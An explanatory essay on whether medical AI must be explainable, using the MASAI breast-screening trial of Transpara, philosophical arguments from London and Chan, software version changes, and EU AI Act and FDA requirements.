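The trial tested radiologists with AI, not AI alone, so it doesn't show that Transpara is superhuman. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* quotes Kristina Lång, who led the research team, as saying that radiologists can safely find more cancers "with the support from AI". No group of radiologists saw the scores without the marks, so we can't tell how much the marks helped. The trial tested the whole arrangement, including any tendency of radiologists to relax when they saw a low score.

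### What the trial found

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next one. The percentages are from epocrates. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 and 1.76 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women, and the numbers of cancers are calculated from these rates and the percentages.

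An interval cancer is one that appears between screenings. Either the radiologists missed it or it grew quickly, so these cancers tend to be more dangerous. The group screened with AI had 12% fewer than the group with double reading, but with only 82 cases against 93, the difference could easily be chance. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a preset margin, and it did. For a screening programme short of radiologists, results at least about as good from far fewer readings are already valuable.

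The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because finding more cancers raises sensitivity whether or not they would ever have caused illness. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Randomisation should have given the two groups roughly the same number of cancers, so the group without AI presumably still has undetected cancers corresponding to most of the other 65 or so. Some of these will be found at the next screening, and finding such cancers earlier may have helped the women in the AI group. Others might grow too slowly ever to make anyone ill, in which case finding such cancers with AI led to unnecessary treatment.

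The kinds of interval cancer that occurred with AI support are mildly reassuring. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, and epocrates reports fewer large ones and fewer of the more aggressive types. Each comparison uses only a subset of an already small number of cases. Nobody has yet shown that AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer. Showing this would take a longer and probably much larger study.

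In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm and had to come back for more tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they didn't, and there were about as many extra recalls as extra cancers detected.

The trial also partly answers the objection to Hinton's AI surgeon that a good average can hide a group of patients who do worse. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour.

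In the abstract reproduced by the French Institut national du cancer, Gommers and colleagues conclude that this kind of screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice". A programme that adopts it will use a system whose individual scores nobody can explain.

### The argument from lithium

Doctors have also prescribed drugs without knowing how they worked. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and that they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs helped was enough for doctors to use them, and London thinks such evidence should also be enough for AI.

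London strengthens the appeal to precedent by arguing that explanations in medicine are often less reliable than the results they are supposed to explain. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development never reach patients, although each had a theory behind it. One of the worst cases London cites is breast cancer surgery. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive operation, because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Any of them could have given a patient this clear and plausible reason, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

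London concludes that a general preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain something in return. The alternative is to treat an AI system much like a drug. Regulators would approve it for a specific task after a comparison with current care, and hospitals would keep checking its results. MASAI closely fits this proposal.

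Boris Babic and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), but they objected only to post hoc explanations, not to models that are readable from the start. A post hoc explanation describes a simpler approximation of the model, so a doctor who reads one may wrongly believe they understand the original. Babic and colleagues thought regulators should care less about whether a system can be explained and more about how it performs in the hands of the people who will use it, with proper clinical trials for at least some of the riskier systems. The later experiments with deliberately biased AI support their argument.

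The pneumonia model is the hardest case for London's position. In London's view, the model correctly predicted a low risk for asthmatic patients given the care they were getting, and the mistake would have been to use the model, untested for that purpose, to decide whom to send home.

This seems correct, but with the invented death rates used earlier, a trial that sent 100 asthmatic patients home based on the model's predictions would have led to about 20 more deaths. The trial might not have revealed why, because asthmatic patients are a minority and the other patients might have done slightly better under the model. A doctor who looked at the asthma graph would have seen the problem before anyone was harmed.

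A trial of AI in breast screening was much safer because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Outcome evidence can replace an explanation most easily where researchers can collect that evidence without exposing patients to the system's worst mistakes. Hinton's autonomous surgeon would be much harder to test this way.

### What doctors will use and what patients are owed

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that patients' health is what matters but deny that the most accurate system always leads to the best health. An AI's advice helps patients only if doctors act on it sensibly, and research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject a program's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Experts are especially prone to this, as are people who have seen the program make a small mistake or who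 find it opaque.

A made-up example shows how a less accurate system could win. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time without help. A black box is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases. A readable model is right 88% of the time, and they follow it in nine cases out of ten. If doctors are no better than chance at choosing when to follow the advice, the results are:

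- Black box: 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 75% = 83.5%
- Readable model: 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 75% = 86.7%

Whether this happens in practice is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task. In 2023, Hatherley and colleagues could fairly say there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI benefited patients. The MASAI trial has since provided some for breast screening, where radiologists evidently made good use of an opaque system. And if explanations raised doctors' trust whether or not the advice was right, as they sometimes did in the experiments with clinicians, doctors would follow the readable model's bad advice too.

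This reply is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures for an AI tested alone and to run trials in which doctors use the system on real patients. It doesn't really set outcome evidence against explanation. If a readable model and a black box are both available, the trial should compare them. MASAI did not include a readable model, and there may not have been a good one, because simple models do poorly on raw pixels.

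In a 2023 article, the philosopher Berman Chan argues that doctors owe patients reasons as part of respectful care, an objection that no accuracy trial could settle. A patient who hears why the doctor suspects a serious illness is less likely to deny it, can make a more informed choice between treatments, and may be more willing to put up with side effects. A doctor who only passes on a machine's result cannot give these reasons. Chan would allow black boxes when the doctor can independently confirm the answer, or when a patient's condition is so bad that there is little to lose.

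Breast screening mostly falls under the first exception. A radiologist who recalls a woman can show her the suspicious spot and explain what the next test is for. If a biopsy finds cancer, the diagnosis is based on the tissue rather than the AI's score.

The woman with the low score is a less comfortable case. Her doctor can't explain why the software gave her a 4, and the only independent confirmation is that one radiologist looked and saw nothing. In answer to the lithium example, Chan says that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but does know from the diagnosis and from trials in similar people why it suits this patient. With a black box, Chan says, the doctor doesn't know which facts about the patient mattered.

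But a doctor in a screening programme could say something very similar to what Chan's doctor says about lithium. The doctor could tell a patient that about 53,000 women had their mammograms read this way, and that they had no more cancers between screenings than women with two readers. That is a reason for the policy rather than for the patient's particular score, but lithium's trials are also evidence for a policy. Chan's argument is stronger against an AI that invents a treatment plan for each patient. If it recommended a drug that nobody had tested for the patient's illness, the doctor would have neither a reason nor a relevant trial to offer.

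Judging by the English citizens' juries, patients may also want less explanation than Chan thinks they are owed. The jurors' preference for accuracy in medicine doesn't remove a duty to the minority who want reasons, but it would be odd to give everyone a less accurate test for that minority's sake.

### A molecule and a software version

Unlike a drug, software changes after it is tested, a weakness in the comparison that neither London's examples nor Chan's reply brings out. Lithium is the same substance it was fifty years ago, so old trials still apply to the drug patients take today. In MASAI, researchers enrolled the first women in April 2021 and published the main results almost five years later, by which time ScreenPoint had replaced the version they tested.

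*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the newer version, 2.1, which became available for clinical use in December 2024. Its architecture has changed, and the company says it trained the model on images from more hospitals and more equipment makers. The newer version is probably better, but a hospital that buys it because of MASAI is relying on evidence about a different model with the same name.

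If each version required a new five-year trial, patients would always get outdated software. A cheaper option, which that study used, is to run both versions on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes doctors already know. This can show within weeks whether the new version ranks cancers higher, but not how radiologists will react to it. If version 2.1 marked twice as many harmless spots, radiologists might recall more women or learn to ignore the marks.

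US law has a partial solution. Since the end of 2022, it has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the product. The manufacturer states in advance what it will modify, how it will test the result and what performance the modified product must reach. A molecule needs no comparable plan. The approach works only as well as the tests in the plan.

Hospitals also replace their X-ray machines, and a network may respond to differences between manufacturers that a radiologist would hardly notice. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* explains that an earlier version of Transpara first adjusted the brightness of each image to remove such differences. This should help, but the networks for COVID-19 learned from many differences besides brightness.

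The software's scale seems to have worked well in first-time screening in Australia. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, 10.6% of examinations scored 10, close to the intended tenth. But for technical reasons the software gave no score to 296 of 7,829 examinations, including those of five women with cancer. Missing scores are easy to handle because the hospital can see them and have two radiologists read those mammograms, but a wrong score would be more dangerous because it looks like any other.

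The Australian radiologists also recalled 9.7% of the women, whereas the Swedish ones recalled about 2%. First screenings usually lead to more recalls because there are no earlier images for comparison, which explains part of the difference. Still, the Swedish finding of "no more false alarms" came from radiologists who recall few women, and it might not hold for those who recall more.

A hospital can monitor its own results, but slowly. A programme that screens 53,000 women would expect about 82 interval cancers if it did as well as the AI group in the trial. Chance alone could move that number up or down by about 18. If a new scanner caused a fifth more interval cancers, the programme might be unable to tell the increase from chance, even after waiting up to two years for the figures.

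A trial shows that a system worked but not which conditions it depended on, which an explanation could reveal. If auditors knew that the network responded partly to the image texture of one manufacturer's machines, the hospital could retest it before buying another make. Auditors and engineers would need a global explanation of the model, or at least reliable answers to specific questions about it. Giving the radiologist a reason for every score would hardly help with this.

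Drug trial results can also fail to hold over time or for different patients. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and a drug tested mainly on young men may affect older women differently. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of harm long after they approve a drug. AI systems need more of this monitoring because both the product and the conditions in which it is used can change within a year.

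### Answers that can be checked directly

An explanation is much less important when people can check the answer itself. In 2026, AI systems found proofs for several famous mathematical conjectures and problems. Some of these proofs are written in a formal language, so a short program can check line by line that each step follows logically from earlier ones. If every step does, and the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, the theorem is true. As with the Erdős result, how the AI found the proof doesn't matter.

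A machine-checked proof doesn't need a trial either. The record of the AI that produced it doesn't matter, because even a system that is wrong 99 times out of 100 is safe to use if the checking program rejects all 99 errors. A diagnostic system with that record would be useless, because doctors have no program to check its diagnoses.

Doctors can check a decision to recall a woman more reliably than a decision not to, because a biopsy can prove that a lump is malignant but no practical test can prove that a breast contains no cancer. According to the interim figures, radiologists recall about 22 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support, and further tests show that about six of those recalled have cancer. Within a few weeks, doctors know fairly reliably whether each recall was right. The other 978 women get no further test. One or two of them will later be diagnosed with an interval cancer,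 and nobody can tell beforehand which.

The available checks are more burdensome than confirming a proof, which takes only a little computer time. The 16 or so women without cancer who have to return for tests go through some anxious days, and a few have a needle put into the breast. Checking every low score with an MRI scan would find some missed cancers, but it would be very expensive and produce many more false alarms.

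Treatment decisions are harder still to check. If a patient dies after an AI recommends surgery, nobody can know whether the patient would have lived without it. Only a comparison between groups can show whether the recommendations do more good than harm. Trials are therefore the main evidence for most of what a medical AI does, despite the problems caused by changing versions and populations. Explanations might add to that evidence, but they can't provide the certainty of a checked proof, because even a true account of why a network gave its answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

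### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some explanation from high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in the law's Annex III, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices. Mammography software is in the second category.

Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain the output.

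A hospital could learn all of this about Transpara without anyone understanding the network. The instructions would need to state that a score of 10 means the most suspicious tenth of exams, give the sensitivity for dense breasts and list the scanners on which the makers have tested the system. This is a global explanation only in a weak sense, since it describes how the system performs and not how it works. It would therefore be hard to argue that Article 13 bans black boxes.

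Article 86 comes closer to what Chan wants. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever used the system, covering the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights. But the right covers only systems listed in Annex III. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A woman whose mammogram had only one reader because the AI gave it a low score therefore couldn't rely on Article 86.

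If a patient waited too long in an emergency department, the hospital might satisfy Article 86 by saying that software put the patient in a low-urgency group, mainly because of a normal pulse and oxygen level, and that a nurse agreed. Article 86 doesn't set a standard for how closely a local explanation like this must match the model's calculation. If the hospital took the two reasons from feature scores, they could seriously mislead the patient about what would have changed the result, and the patient would have no way to know.

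These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
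| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU has gained time without fixing them. The demands for explanation, at least, look fairly modest.

Medical devices may never come under Article 13 directly. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the negotiators of the Omnibus agreed in May 2026 to keep them fully within the Act, but the European Commission has proposed a separate reform of the rules for medical devices. Osborne Clarke explains that under this reform, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would no longer apply to devices directly. The Commission would only have to take those requirements into account when writing more detailed rules for devices. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that Germany's association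 of testing organisations, the TÜV-Verband, has warned against the change. The European Parliament planned to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### What the US regulator requires

The FDA has cleared Transpara for sale without requiring a reason for each score. Makers of such software usually have to show that it is about as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market, often with a study in which radiologists read the same images with and without it. In 2024 the agency and its British and Canadian counterparts published nonbinding principles that encourage makers to tell users about a model's logic where that information is available. The FDA will accept good evidence of performance, along with a label stating the product's purpose and limits.

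Explanations have a more important legal role for software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. Under a 2016 law, some programs that advise doctors are exempt if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the program. The demand for reviewable logic that Jabbour's trial tested comes from this law. Software that analyses medical images, such as Transpara, can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are.

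A program that recommends antibiotics from a patient's record might qualify. It would have to show the doctor which symptoms and test results it had used and which guideline or study supported the choice. The doctor needs a justification they can check, like the argument about scurvy, but it would not have to describe the program's internal calculation faithfully.

The exemption assumes that doctors who can review the software's reasons will catch its errors. That may often be true when doctors can check the explanation against the patient's record, but the experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume it in general. Companies also have a strong incentive to present their software's reasons well enough to avoid regulation, and a convincing explanation can then replace the evidence that would have shown whether the advice was good. The FDA's rules avoid this problem for breast screening,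 because no explanation can exempt that software from review.
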